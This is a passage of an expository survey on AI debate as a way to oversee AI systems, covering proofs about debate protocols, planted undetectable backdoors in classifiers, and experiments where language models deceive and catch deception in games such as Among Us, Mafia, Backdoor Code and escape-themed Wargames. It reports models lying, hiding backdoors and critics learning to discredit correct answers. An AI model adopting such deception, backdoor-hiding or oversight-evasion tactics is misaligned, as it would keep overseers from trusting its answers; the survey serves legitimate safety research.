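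The debaters do almost all of the work in a debate, so the judge's labour is not the obstacle. In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) count how many bits of a debate the judge must read when both debaters have unlimited computing power. For a calculation of about a million elementary logical operations, Alice writes down the result of every operation, and Bob points to one that he says is wrong. The judge reads the 20 bits that identify Bob's choice, then three bits from Alice's record, which give that operation's two inputs and its output. These 23 bits settle the dispute. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that for every problem that debates of polynomial length can decide, there is a debate in which the number of bits the judge reads grows only as the logarithm of the size of the input.

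### A weak honest debater against an unlimited liar

In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) limited the honest debater's computing power but not the dishonest debater's. They call the protocol doubly efficient because the judge does little work and the honest debater does only modestly more than the task itself requires.

The task is a set of instructions that takes *T* steps to carry out, some of which require human judgement. In one example, a researcher wants to know whether caffeine helps college students learn. The instructions are to search for studies, leave out any with clear methodological flaws, and analyse the rest statistically. Deciding whether a flaw is clear requires judgement, so the theory treats people as a black box that can be questioned but not inspected. The debaters use what they learned in training to predict what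 people would say, and only the judge questions real people.

Suppose first that people always give the same answer to the same question. The protocol then has three moves:

1. Alice carries out the instructions and writes down every step.
2. Bob names a step that he says is wrong.
3. The judge checks that step and nothing else, consulting human judgement if the step calls for it.

If Alice is honest, any step Bob names will pass. If her conclusion is false, at least one step must be wrong, and an honest Bob can find it by carrying out the instructions himself and comparing the results. His work is roughly proportional to the length of the task, but the number of questions people must answer stays constant.

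Unlimited power doesn't help the liar here. She can search for the most misleading false record, but any record that ends in a false conclusion contains a wrong step. Bob needs only enough power to do the task once, and an honest debater with that much power has *d* and *s* both equal to 1 in the three-step model of a debate. The proof therefore requires the honest debater to be able to do the task, but not to match the liar's capability. For tasks that qualify, this is a stronger guarantee than the equal-capability reply offers.

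### When human judgements vary

People often disagree, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues also prove a version in which the answer to a question is a matter of probability:

1. At each step, Alice states a probability. For example, she might say that a person asked about a certain study has a 75 per cent chance of finding a clear flaw in it.
2. The debaters draw the result of the step at random with that probability. To keep the draw fair, each of them asks a fresh copy of the other for a random number, and the two numbers together determine the result.
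3. Bob may stop the debate if he thinks that Alice's probability is wrong.
4. If he stops it, the judge puts that one question to many people. Alice wins if the share who agree is close enough to her figure, and otherwise Bob wins.
5. If Bob never stops it, the result of the last step is the verdict.

A liar could cheat a little at every step. In a task of 1,000 steps, Alice might misstate each probability by a tenth of a percentage point, too little for a survey to detect. If all these errors were in the same direction, they could change the chance of a "yes" at the end by as much as 100 percentage points.

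The theorem therefore needs a stability condition, called a Lipschitz condition. If the probability of every human judgement changes by at most δ, the probability of the final answer must change by less than *K* × δ, for some fixed number *K*. If *K* is 2, Alice's shading can move the final probability by less than 0.2 percentage points. Under this condition the honest side wins at least 60 per cent of the time against any liar, and repeating the debate and taking the majority verdict can bring that figure as close to 100 per cent as desired. The number of the judge's questions grows with the square of *K*, so the protocol saves effort only when *K* is well below the square root of *T*.

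A constant number of questions can still be large. With *K* equal to 1, the figures in the published protocol work out to about 20 million samples of human judgement on the disputed step. The proof concerns how the number of questions grows, and a practical version would surely use looser tolerances, but the theorem as it stands would not cover that version.

The more serious restriction is that Alice must write out an argument that people could, with enough patience, check from beginning to end. She may devise the plan herself and add a justification for it, but she has to include every step. Obfuscated arguments cause no trouble in this setting because an honest Bob can examine all the steps and find any flaw. The restriction also excludes many of the cases for which people wanted debate. Brown-Cohen and colleagues note that a very capable system might reach an answer by a route that can't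 be written out at manageable length in a form humans could check. They also say that their model may overstate how well the debaters can predict human judgement.

### Making the prover find the error

Recursion avoided writing everything out, but it let a liar break an easy question into hard parts and leave the opponent to find the flawed one. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) shifts this burden to the debater who breaks up the question. The protocol dates from 2025, and the 2026 version corrects an error in its main theorem.

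Alice is the prover and Bob is the estimator. Bob doesn't attack anything. He says how likely each claim is to be true, and Alice has to find a place where he is wrong. A debate goes as follows:

1. Alice answers the question yes or no, and Bob gives a probability that the answer is yes. Alice receives a small opening reward that is larger, on average, the more Bob's figure favours her answer.
2. Alice says whether Bob's figure for the current claim is too high, too low or about right.
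3. She breaks the claim into a few subclaims that together would settle it.
4. Bob assigns probabilities to the subclaims, including how they depend on one another.
5. The protocol draws a set of truth values at random from Bob's probabilities and works out what they imply for the current claim. If the result differs from his earlier figure in the direction that Alice predicted, she gains. If it differs in the other direction, she loses.
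6. Alice chooses one subclaim for the next round, and they return to the second move. The stakes rise each time.
7. In the last round, human judgement settles the chosen subclaim, and Alice gains or loses by comparison with Bob's figure.

Whatever Alice gains, Bob loses.

In the 100-step argument with one false step that neither debater can find, Bob no longer has to name that step. He can say that the conclusion is certainly false, that exactly one step is wrong, and that each is equally likely to be the wrong one. Each step then has a 99 per cent chance of being true. These probabilities are consistent, so Alice gains nothing from the consistency check. She has to pick a step and say that 99 per cent is too low or too high. If she says "too low", she gains 0.01 in the 99 cases out of 100 where the step is true and loses 0.99 in the remaining case, which averages zero. Saying "too high"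 also averages zero. Alice can't expect to gain from either answer because she doesn't know where the flaw is.

An honest Bob therefore only needs figures with no error that Alice could notice, and need not know the truth about every subclaim. The proof constructs these figures with a procedure that starts by treating every combination of answers as equally likely. Whenever a test that Alice could perform distinguishes the figures from the truth, the procedure adjusts them to pass that test. Brown-Cohen and colleagues show that this process must end after a limited number of corrections, which also limits how much computation Bob's finished strategy needs.

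### How able the estimator has to be

The theorem has one part for each side. Let *h* be the number of levels at which Alice breaks claims down, and let ρ measure how sensitive her argument is to errors in its parts.

- When the prover is honest, knows the answers to her own subclaims and has a stable argument, her expected payoff is at least 1/ρʰ⁺¹, whatever the estimator does and however powerful he is.
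- When the prover sometimes answers falsely, some estimator with limited power can hold her average payoff to at most that same amount multiplied by the share of questions she gets right, plus a small error η.

A prover who answers 80 per cent of questions correctly can expect at most about 80 per cent of the payoff an honest prover would get, so training that maximises payoff should push her towards correct answers.

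The power requirement depends on who is honest. An honest prover doesn't have to match her opponent at all. An honest estimator needs more computation than the prover, because his strategy consults hers many times. With questions of length *n* and *q* subclaims per claim, the number of consultations grows in proportion to

*q* × 8^*q* × *n* × *h*² / η².

Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe the estimator's effort as comparable to the prover's. This is true in the theorist's sense, because the effort grows only polynomially in *n*, *h* and 1/η once the number of subclaims is fixed, but the amount of computation can still be enormous. Suppose there are five subclaims per claim, three levels, questions of 1,000 bits and a ρ of 2. To guarantee this way that the prover answers correctly more than 90 per cent of the time, the formula gives nearly a quadrillion consultations, before any constant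 factor. Each additional subclaim per claim multiplies that figure by more than eight, so the 100-step argument would have to proceed in small groups of steps. These figures are upper limits from one method of proof, and a trained estimator might need far fewer consultations, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that an honest debater will beat an equally capable liar when both have the same time to think.

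The proof establishes that a winning estimator of limited size exists, but not how to obtain it. The correction process cannot be run, because it compares Bob's figures with true answers that nobody has. The estimator is also tailored to a particular prover, so Bob may need a different one if Alice changes. Game theorists call this arrangement a Stackelberg equilibrium, in which a leader commits to a strategy and a follower then responds as well as possible. For training, Brown-Cohen and colleagues recommend updating the estimator several times for each update of the prover, so that Alice always faces an opponent who has adapted to her. The guarantee is also an average over questions, so the payoff may favour the wrong side on any single question.

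### Why stability affects usefulness and not safety

An argument is ρ-stable if small errors in its parts cause only proportionately small errors in its conclusion. More exactly, if each subclaim has at most an ε chance of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a ρ × ε chance of being wrong, no matter how the errors coincide.

Suppose a conclusion is true if most studies of a drug support it, and two thirds of them do. To overturn the majority, one sixth of all the studies would have to fail, which is a quarter of the supporting ones. If that quarter is chosen at random, each supporting study has a one in four chance of failing, and the conclusion is certain to be overturned. So ρ is 4, whether there are 99 studies or 9,000. By contrast, an argument in which every one of 100 steps must be true has a ρ of 100.

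The stability condition protects an honest prover from a dishonest estimator. Suppose all 100 steps are true and Bob pretends, as before, that exactly one is false. His estimate for each step is off by only one percentage point, so Alice earns 0.01 for exposing him, even though he has denied a true conclusion outright. A dishonest prover whose argument has one hidden flaw would average zero. The difference is so small that detecting it would take on the order of a hundred debates. When an argument is stable, Bob can't reach a badly wrong conclusion through errors this small, so Alice's reward for exposing him is larger.

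The limit on a dishonest prover's payoff holds even if her argument is unstable and full of subclaims that nobody can settle. Without stability, the protocol therefore fails by rejecting true answers, but it still doesn't reward false ones. This is why Brown-Cohen and colleagues say they need stability for usefulness but not for safety. Developers could tell when a prover had no stable argument, because her average payoff would be lower than the known honest payoff.

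In Brown-Cohen and colleagues' software example, Alice writes code and Bob doubts that it works. If neither can find a bug, Bob can assign low probabilities to her claims, and she must then provide enough tests that her conclusion still holds if any one of them is unreliable. Many true statements lack this kind of support. A mathematical proof, for example, fails if one step fails, and the researchers suggest leaving such claims to software that checks formal proofs.

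### Checking at random

For stable arguments, the honest opponent may need very little skill. In *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, Li, Xun and colleagues (2026) handle the same class of problems with simpler rules. Alice breaks her claim into subclaims and states which are true. Bob either shows that the argument is too sensitive to errors, in which case Alice loses, or picks one subclaim at random for the next round. At the bottom level, a person judges the remaining subclaim.

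Suppose Alice says that 66 of 99 papers support a conclusion that needs a majority. If the conclusion is false, at most 49 do, so she is wrong about at least 17 of her 66. Checking one of the 66 at random finds an error about 26 per cent of the time, and ten independent checks find at least one about 95 per cent of the time. If she claims only 50 of the 99 papers, a single error may make the conclusion false, and Bob would have to check all 50. He can then object that her argument is too sensitive.

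Bob has to calculate how sensitive Alice's argument is, but he doesn't have to suspect any particular paper or know that she is lying. He can also use the calculation to weight his random choices when some subclaims matter more than others. Li and colleagues prove that following these rules honestly is each side's best strategy whatever the other does, and that this holds on every individual question, not just on average. The number of repetitions grows roughly as ρʰ. With 99 subclaims per claim and three levels, there are 970,299 subclaims at the bottom, but if ρ is 4 then ρʰ is only 64.

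A further proof shows that no other rules can do substantially better while treating human judgement as a black box. If the best available argument has sensitivity ρ at each of h levels, any protocol needs on the order of ρʰ queries to find a false subclaim with reasonable probability. For an argument that depends on every one of its 100 steps, that means something like 100 queries. Doubly-efficient debate still requires this work but gives it to Bob, who examines every step himself before the judge looks at one. A cleverer opponent could do better only by using something the black-box model leaves out, such as an experienced physicist's sense of where an argument of this type tends to go wrong.

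If random checks are enough, the judge might not need an opponent. Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) argue in *How to Avoid Debate* that debate's need for two equally able systems, one of them truthful, may be unrealistic. They design single-prover protocols for robust computations, whose results stay the same if a small fraction of the human answers change. The number of answers the judge must check depends on that fraction, not on the length of the computation. Tasks can be made robust through repetition, such as asking several people the same question and taking the majority answer.

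Chen and colleagues also cite a proof by Barbara, Chiesa and Guan that no single-prover method of this kind works for every computation. If the result depends on every answer, the judge would have to check every answer. A second debater is most valuable in these cases, because when one of the thousands of steps behind a conclusion is wrong, the opponent has the resources to look for the error and the judge doesn't.

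### Flaws that equal computing power cannot find

Computing power doesn't always give an honest debater the knowledge it needs. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) considered a company hired to train a model for a client, such as a bank that wants a classifier to approve or refuse loans. The classifier does well on all the bank's tests, but the company keeps a secret key that lets it get any application approved by altering a few insignificant digits.

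Goldwasser and colleagues prove two results about an examiner who lacks the key and is limited to polynomial time:

| | What the examiner has | What the examiner cannot do | Models covered | Assumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black-box result | The ability to run the honest model and the tampered one | Find a single input on which they differ | Any classifier | Secure digital signatures exist |
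| White-box result | The model's full description and its training data | Tell a tampered model from an honest one | Two kinds of simple model built on random features | Certain problems about lattices, or about finding hidden structure in random data, are hard |

These assumptions are standard in cryptography, though nobody has proved them. An examiner with unlimited computing power could find the flaw, so the result doesn't contradict the 2018 theorem.

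Suppose that Alice planted such a backdoor and claims in a debate that the model is clean. Bob has the same computing power, model and training data, but he can't show that she is lying, and no realistic increase in his computing power would change this. Unlike the author of an obfuscated argument, Alice knows where the flaw is. If Bob had the key, he would win easily by showing the judge two nearly identical applications, one refused and one approved. Capability parity must therefore include knowledge as well as computing power. Even copies of one model, which share everything in their weights, can differ in knowledge if one has received a secret since training.

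If a third party planted the backdoor, neither debater has the key, so the outcome depends on which debater bears the burden of proof, as it does with obfuscated arguments.

The theorem doesn't show how often such flaws would occur. It is about backdoors that someone plants deliberately in classifiers, and a flaw that arises by accident may be much easier to find. The white-box constructions cover simple networks, and Goldwasser and colleagues leave open whether they extend to other popular training methods. Some defences also don't require detecting the backdoor. A client could verify that the company trained the model correctly, including its random choices. Adding noise to each input can also disrupt the altered digits, but only if the client knows how large the alterations may be.

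### Equal information and evidence that nobody can fake

An older result in economics shows what equal knowledge can achieve. In *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (1986), Paul Milgrom and John Roberts asked when rival parties will lead a decision-maker to the choice that full information would support. The parties can be vague or omit facts, but they cannot make false statements, because the decision-maker can verify whatever they report.

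Suppose a regulator must set a limit on a factory's emissions. The factory wants a lenient limit and the residents nearby want a strict one. Both hold the same ten studies, which they can submit or withhold but not forge. The regulator is naive and takes the submitted studies at face value, ignoring what might be missing. If the factory submits only the four that favour it and the limit comes out too lenient, the residents gain by submitting the other six. Likewise, if the residents' selection makes the limit too strict, the factory gains by submitting the studies they left out. Whenever the decision is wrong, one side prefers the decision that full information would support and can bring it about by revealing everything, so no equilibrium leaves the regulator misled.

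With only one informed party, the regulator would need to be sophisticated enough to treat a missing study as bad news. A well-informed opponent makes this suspicion unnecessary, which is what debate is supposed to do for a weak judge. But the opponent must have conflicting interests, because if the factory and the residents both gained from the same mistake, neither would correct it. The opponent must also know what the other side knows. A study that only the factory has seen would be like the secret key to a backdoor, because the residents could not reveal it.

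The result depends most on the studies being genuine. If both sides could forge them, the regulator couldn't tell which documents to believe, and revealing everything would no longer guarantee the right decision. Neither side could fake the pixels in OpenAI's photograph game or the marked quotations in the New York debates. The complexity proofs rely in the same way on the judge reliably answering the last small question, but the physics debates often had nothing comparable.

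## Measurements of lying and of catching lies

In the proofs, a debater's ability is the number of computing steps it can perform. Language models have no such single measure of ability. Critics of the equal-capability reply suspect that models are usually better at lying than at catching lies, because lying takes little effort and catching lies takes a lot. Researchers have tested this mostly by having models play bluffing games, and their results conflict.

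### Why lying might cost less, or more

A lying debater needs only one plausible falsehood and can put it where evidence is scarce. Its opponent has to search all the liar's claims, find the false part and prove it false in a few sentences. This search is practically hopeless in an obfuscated argument.

But a lie also has to fit every fact that anyone can check, as Bob's did in the cat-and-dog game, so the opponent needs to find only one that doesn't.

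As a rough calculation, suppose the debaters can check 50 facts, and a given lie has a 5 per cent chance of clashing with each of them, independently of the others. A lie picked at random survives all 50 checks about 8 per cent of the time. But a capable liar that can think up 30 lies and test each one privately has a 91 per cent chance of finding at least one that survives. With 200 checkable facts, that chance falls to about 0.1 per cent, and the liar would have to test some 20,000 lies to have an even chance. So being able to choose which lie to tell is a large advantage on topics with few checkable facts and a small one on topics with many.

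A debater can also acquire private information by working something out, even if it is a copy of its opponent and nobody has given it a secret. In the online discussion of the 2018 paper by Irving and colleagues, a commenter pointed out that a debater with plenty of time to prepare could run a large computation that its opponent has not run. It could then lie about the result, because the opponent couldn't repeat the computation during the debate.

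### Attacking an honest answer

If the dishonest debater is the critic, the honest debater has to defend an answer and the liar chooses where to attack it. A commenter in the same discussion of Irving and colleagues described how this could work. Alice is honest and well calibrated, so she is overconfident about some of her claims and underconfident about as many others. Bob picks half of her claims, thinks about each for twice as long as she did, and attacks the one where she turns out to have been most overconfident.

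Suppose the errors in Alice's stated probabilities follow a bell curve centred on zero, with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. If she makes two claims, the more overconfident one is on average about 3 points too high. With 20 claims, the most overconfident is on average about 9 points too high, and with 100, about 13. She is equally honest and careful in each case. Bob can therefore show the judge a real error even when Alice's answer is right, and the error looks worse when the answer is longer.

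The commenter concluded that this kind of debate disadvantages answers that rest on many weak lines of argument. Alice could reply that she reasoned as well as anyone could in the time she had, but the judge would then need a standard for good reasoning under time pressure, and there is no generally accepted one. Another participant was relatively optimistic that some change to the rules would solve the problem.

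In that discussion, a participant who appears to be one of the paper's authors also raised an early doubt about equal capability. He wrote that using the same model on both sides would "hopefully" equalise their abilities, but in practice he expected a model to argue one side better than the other. He therefore did not count shared weights as a large advantage of AI debate over human debate.

### From ratings to odds

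Several of the studies below report Elo ratings, a system from chess in which the difference between two players' ratings predicts who will win. Applied to lying, it gives each model one rating for deceiving and another for detecting. If *D* is the liar's deception rating and *C* is its opponent's detection rating, the chance that the opponent wins is

1 / (1 + 10^((*D* − *C*)/400)).

Two debaters with equal ratings each have a 50 per cent chance of winning. A 400-point lead gives the liar odds of ten to one, which leaves the opponent with about a 9 per cent chance.

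Suppose a model is rated 1500 at deceiving and 1300 at detecting. If two copies play each other and one lies, the liar has a 200-point advantage. The formula gives 1 / (1 + 10^0.5), or 1 / 4.16, so the honest copy catches the liar about 24 per cent of the time, even though the two have identical weights. In the three-step model of a debate, this 24 per cent corresponds to the product *dsj*, which must exceed one half for honesty to be the better strategy.

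Making the model more capable doesn't change the honest copy's chance of winning if both ratings rise by the same amount. If each new version gains 100 points at deceiving and 50 at detecting, the difference reaches 400 points after four versions and the honest copy wins only 9 per cent of its games. If those gains are reversed, the difference disappears after four versions and the honest copy wins half its games. The equal-capability reply therefore depends on which skill grows faster.

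### Deception and detection in Among Us

Golechha and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Among Us*, measured both lying and catching lies with a text version of a popular video game. Five crewmates and two impostors share a spaceship, and only the impostors know who is who. Crewmates do tasks, while impostors pretend to do tasks and kill crewmates when nobody is looking. When someone reports a body or calls a meeting, players talk for three rounds and vote to eject a suspect. Crewmates win by finishing all the tasks or ejecting both impostors, and impostors win by killing enough crewmates or lasting 50 steps.

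The players were 18 language models, which received the rules but no advice on how to deceive. Over 2,054 games, each model earned a deception rating from its games as an impostor and a detection rating from its games as a crewmate. Both ratings started at 1500 and changed after every game by 32 times the difference between the actual result (1 for a win, 0 for a loss) and the expected result. An impostor with a 76 per cent chance of winning therefore gained 8 points for a win and lost 24 for a loss.

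Reasoning models such as DeepSeek R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which were trained by reinforcement learning to solve problems, were much better at deceiving than the other models, but they detected lies about as well as smaller models without such training. Newer models also tended to have higher deception ratings, but not higher detection ratings. In a separate set of 400 games between Llama 3.3 and the much smaller Phi-4, Llama 3.3 did better as an impostor and Phi-4 did better as a crewmate.

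If the pattern holds for debate, the gap between skill at lying and skill at catching lies widens as models improve, and pitting a liar against a copy of itself protects the judge less each year. But all 18 models date from April 2025 or earlier, and the detection rating measures lie-catching only indirectly, because crewmates can win by finishing their tasks without catching anyone, and an impostor can win by killing efficiently and saying little.

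Team play may also make models' detection skills look more similar than they are. Golechha and Garriga-Alonso assigned models to the seven places at random, so a model that was good at detecting lies was one of five crewmates, most of them other models. If a team's strength is the average of its members' skills, replacing one of the five crewmates with a player 200 points better raises the average by 40 points and the team's chance of winning an even game to about 56 per cent. Replacing one of the two impostors with a player 200 points better raises the average by 100 points and the chance to 64 per cent. Detection ratings would then vary less than deception ratings even if the models differed equally in both skills.

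An older and simpler game gives some evidence that better models are better at using discussion to avoid suspicion. In O'Gara's *Hoodwinked* (2023), players voted out the more advanced models in 36 per cent of games and the less advanced ones in 51 per cent. The advanced models were hardly more careful about when they killed, since 20 per cent of their murders had a witness, against 21 per cent for the others. In 19 of 24 pairings, players who had witnessed nothing were less likely to vote against the more advanced model. The advantage therefore probably arose in the discussion, though the comparison doesn't measure how well advanced models detect deception.

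The Among Us experiments are more encouraging for the version of debate in which each debater can read the other's activations. Golechha and Garriga-Alonso trained linear probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activations, on Phi-4 using examples of honesty and dishonesty unrelated to the game. Given one deceptive and one honest move from the game, one such probe rated the deceptive move as more deceptive 99 per cent of the time. For outright lies the figure was 94 per cent.

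These figures may overstate how well the probe detects deception. Deception and the impostor role nearly coincided in the data, so a probe could score well by detecting the role, and the probes also reacted to harmless uses of words like "suspicion". A probe also provides no argument that its user could present to the judge, so in the three-step model it would raise only *d*.

### Four games of oversight

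In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) studied how skill at deceiving and skill at overseeing each grow with general ability. One player, called Houdini, tries to get past oversight, and the other, called the Guard, tries to stop it. They measured general ability with ratings from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote between two models' answers. They calculated separate Houdini and Guard ratings in four games and fitted a line to each set of ratings. The slope is how many rating points a model gains in that role for each point of general ability.

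| Game | What the Guard does | Side that gains more from general ability | Guard's success against a Houdini 400 general points stronger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Five villagers look for one secret killer | Guard | 13.5% |
| Debate | A judge reads two debaters and picks the true side | Guard | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | An auditor looks for a hidden malfunction in a program | Houdini | 10.0% |
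| Wargames | A monitor tries to stop an AI escaping in a role-played story | Guard | 9.4% |

Engels and colleagues calculated the success rates assuming that oversight can proceed in stages. A trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then becomes trusted and oversees the next. Every stage has to succeed, and they chose the number of stages that gave the best overall odds.

Debate's 51.7 per cent is by far the highest figure, but it is less than two points better than guessing, since a judge who tosses a coin is right half the time. A random player in the other games almost never wins. In Debate the Guard is the judge and both debaters count as Houdini, so the figure also isn't the rate at which an honest debater beats a liar.

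The slopes are more relevant to the equal-capability reply. More capable debaters were no better at defeating the judge, while more capable judges did better. Each result paired one Houdini model with one Guard model, which implies that a single model argued both sides. Every improvement in the liar therefore came with an equal improvement in its opponent, and the two cancelled out, as the reply predicts. The debaters' slope would also be flat if the judge ignored them and relied on its own knowledge, which it could have done on the general-knowledge questions in the main experiment. But Engels and colleagues found a similar pattern on the QuALITY stories, which the judge could not see. On a fourth set of questions, neither the judges nor the debaters improved much with general ability.

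The success rates describe a Guard who is much weaker than Houdini. Comparing the heights of their lines at the same level of general ability shows what happens when the two are equal. In Mafia and Wargames the Guard's line is steeper, so the Guard's chances against an equally able Houdini improve as both become more capable. The opposite happened in Among Us.

In Backdoor Code, the Guard is ahead among weaker models and Houdini among stronger ones. This can happen even when the two players have equal general ability, as an invented example shows. Suppose that at a general rating of 1000 the Guard is rated 1100 at the game and Houdini 900, and that each further point of general rating adds 0.2 points to the Guard's game rating and 0.7 to Houdini's. The Guard then wins 76 per cent of games when both players have a general rating of 1000, 50 per cent at 1400 and 24 per cent at 1800.

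Houdini's steep line in that game is less worrying than it looks, because stronger models mostly improved at programming and not at concealment. To win, Houdini had to alter a program so that it still passed its tests, gave a wrong output on an input of Houdini's choice, and did not arouse the auditor's suspicion. Stronger models more often wrote backdoors that worked, but their working backdoors were no more likely to fool the auditor.

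Mafia and Among Us are similar games, and it isn't clear why they gave opposite results. The Mafia experiment had a single killer and no tasks to finish, so the outcome depended entirely on talk and votes. Engels and colleagues also related skill to a rating based on people's preferences, whereas the strongest contrast in Among Us was between models with and without reinforcement learning on tasks. At the least, the disagreement shows that the rules of a game and the choice of models can determine which skill appears to grow faster.

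### A liar, a witness and a voter

Mini-Mafia is the game closest in form to a debate because, in effect, an informed truth-teller and a liar argue before an uninformed judge. *Deceive, Detect, and Disclose* (Costa and Vicente, 2025) introduces it as a four-player version of Mafia. The killer removes one villager on the first night, and the detective learns who the killer is. The killer, the detective and the remaining villager then exchange short messages for two rounds and vote. Since the killer and the detective normally accuse each other, the villager's vote usually decides the game.

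Costa and Vicente had ten models play 14,000 games and scored each model in all three roles. They describe the result with a formula:

log-odds that the liar wins = *v* × (*m* − *t*),

where *m* is the killer's skill at deceiving, *t* is the detective's skill at getting the truth across, and *v* is the villager's sensitivity to the difference between them. This is the Elo formula with the judge added. When *v* is zero the villager votes at random. When *v* doubles, the odds are squared, so a truth-teller who won 75 per cent of the time (odds of three to one) would win 90 per cent (nine to one). The same holds for a liar who is ahead. In this formula, a more sensitive judge helps whichever side argues better, honest or not.

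The truth-teller's side won about 65 per cent of the games. Models that were good at one of the three skills were not always good at the others. GPT-5 Mini was best at getting the truth across, while Grok 3 Mini was the best judge, voting correctly 85.7 per cent of the time. Claude Sonnet 4, a larger and generally stronger model, judged correctly only 50.6 per cent of the time, no better than chance and worse than some models with only 7 or 8 billion parameters. Two debaters of equal general ability could therefore differ greatly in the skills a debate requires.

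Liars won some games because of their opponents' mistakes rather than clever lying. As the detective, Llama 3.1 8B failed to reveal its role in 69.9 per cent of games, even though that was the most useful thing it could have told the villager. The honest students in the New York debates similarly failed to use decisive evidence they had. Speaking order also mattered, as Irving and his co-authors had feared. Speaking last gave the killer an advantage of about six percentage points and the detective about seven.

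The formula predicts that a liar and a truth-teller of equal skill each win half the time. Costa and Vicente assumed this when they derived the formula, so it isn't a finding. If truth had a natural advantage, it would only raise every detective's score. The experiment can therefore rank the models in each role, but it cannot show whether telling the truth is easier than lying.

### Answers and their critics

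Early evidence from ordinary answers, rather than games, was more favourable to the reply. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), Saunders, Yeh and colleagues compared models of different sizes that wrote summaries and then criticised them. Flaws were harder to find in the larger models' summaries, but those models' greater skill as critics outweighed this, so they were more successful at criticising their own work. This remained true when the researchers counted only summaries in which people had found a flaw. OpenAI's *AI-written critiques help humans notice flaws* (2022) reports that scale improved the writing of critiques more than the writing of summaries.

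Having a model criticise its own answer approximates capability parity well, because the same model does both jobs. But the critic's task is easier than in debate, because a model that makes a mistake in a summary isn't trying to hide it. Saunders and colleagues also noted that their training data contained more critiques of larger models' answers, which may have helped the larger critics. They saw no strong reason to think the trend was fundamental, and they did not know whether it would survive if both the writer and the critic were trained with reinforcement learning. The Among Us results strengthen that last doubt, since the models that had become much better at deceiving but no better at detecting deception were the ones trained with reinforcement learning. However, their developers had trained them to solve tasks, not to catch one another's lies.

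Even a critic that beats the writer may not help the judge. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) ran experiments on code and logic puzzles in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*. They found that a critic helped only when it was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checked the critic's claims. How much better a model was at criticising than at solving did not predict whether debate would help.

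### Arguing against one's own beliefs

If lying puts a debater at a disadvantage, a model should argue less persuasively for a position it believes to be false. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) tested this with moral dilemmas and questions of opinion. They asked four models each question five times and took the most common answer as the model's belief. They then reworded the questions and dropped any question on which a model changed its answer, which left 145 of 300. The models debated these questions with a weaker model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, as the judge.

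All four models won more often when they argued for what they believed. Carro and colleagues take this as evidence that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie. They then had another model, GPT-5, compare pairs of arguments that the same debater had written on opposite sides of a question, without telling it which side the debater believed. GPT-5 judged that the arguments against the debater's beliefs were clearer and more relevant and cited more evidence. Those arguments also attacked the opponent more.

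Oddly, the better arguments lost. Carro and colleagues suggest that lying takes people more effort and leads them to tell longer, more elaborate stories, which may look like higher quality, but they doubt that this applies to AI systems. The judge's own opinions may also explain the result. Over repeated debates on the same question, the judge chose the same side about 85 per cent of the time, whichever models were arguing. If the judge tended to share the debaters' beliefs, as models with similar training might, then the side they believed would win even with the weaker argument. Honesty itself would then give no advantage, and an honest debater would lose whenever the judge started with a false belief.

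The experiment also leaves out the main difficulty of lying, which is keeping a story consistent with checkable facts, because none of the questions had an answer that anyone could verify. The quality ratings show that models can argue well for positions they don't hold when nothing can contradict them, but not that they could do so about a proof or a computer program.

### Bluffing games and checkable claims

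The social games largely omit the same difficulty. If an impostor in Among Us claims to have been in the engine room, only a player who was there, or who saw the impostor elsewhere, can contradict it. In Mini-Mafia, the detective knows the truth but has no evidence beyond its own word. These games have very few checkable facts, which is when a liar does best in the earlier calculation. A debate about a story the debaters can quote, or about a program the judge can run, has many more.

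Crewmates and ordinary Mafia villagers are also at a disadvantage because they don't know who is lying, while the liars know everyone's role, or at least their own. These games test whether a model can infer a hidden role from someone's behaviour. A debater with the same knowledge as its opponent would not have this disadvantage, because it can start from the answer it believes to be true and look for where the opponent's case departs from it.

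Much of the deception in these games would also matter less in a debate with strict rules. *Lies We Can See* (2026) cites Milkowski and Weninger (2026) as finding that models in the text version of Among Us deceive mainly by equivocating rather than telling outright lies.

An equivocating impostor says nothing definite enough to refute, but a dishonest debater has to defend a particular answer, and rules such as cross-examination can force it to commit to details. The game in *Lies We Can See* is even less like a debate, because it takes place in a three-dimensional world where players can also mislead others by how they move and act.

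For these reasons, the games probably understate how well an honest debater would do on questions with plenty of checkable evidence. Backdoor Code is the better comparison for such questions because the auditor can at least read the whole program. The stronger models were no better at hiding working backdoors there.

In other respects the games are too easy for the honest side. The players know that someone is lying, and the lie is simply about who did what. The liar also knows exactly which of its statements are false, so no game of this kind can produce an obfuscated argument. People would most want to use debate on questions they cannot check themselves, and many of those are more like the physics problems than like a story with quotable text. A liar that can choose what to argue about will look for the parts of such a question that the evidence doesn't settle.

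## Training experiments and whether self-play keeps debaters matched

The bluffing games tested models as their developers had released them. In the debate proposal, the debaters also train against each other, which might bring skill at lying and skill at catching lies closer together. Irving and colleagues expected this self-play to help. A debater starts against an equally inexperienced opponent, and whenever one side improves, the other has to improve to keep up.

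Training could also make the skills unequal, because it rewards whatever wins before a particular judge, and one role may have easier ways to win than the other. Three experiments published in 2026 gave different results. In one, a critic kept the judge reliable and the answers improved, but only after the researchers capped the length of the critic's statements. In another, the answers improved while the critic learned to discredit correct ones. In the third, strengthening the critic made almost no difference.

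### Why shared weights can hold unequal skills

In the 2018 game, both debaters state answers and attack each other's, so they practise the same skills. The 2026 experiments instead had a proposer and a critic, and a model may become better at one role than the other.

One reason is that the critic reads the finished answer before writing anything, so it can attack whichever step looks weakest, while the proposer has to write an answer that will survive any attack. Researchers can't correct for this by having both write at once or by reversing the order, because the critic needs an answer to criticise. They can let the proposer reply to the critique, but then the proposer has the last word.

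The proposer and critic also have different tasks. On a mathematics question, the proposer has to solve the problem, while the critic has to find an error in the solution or invent one that the judge will believe. Practice at solving problems may do little to help with finding or inventing errors.

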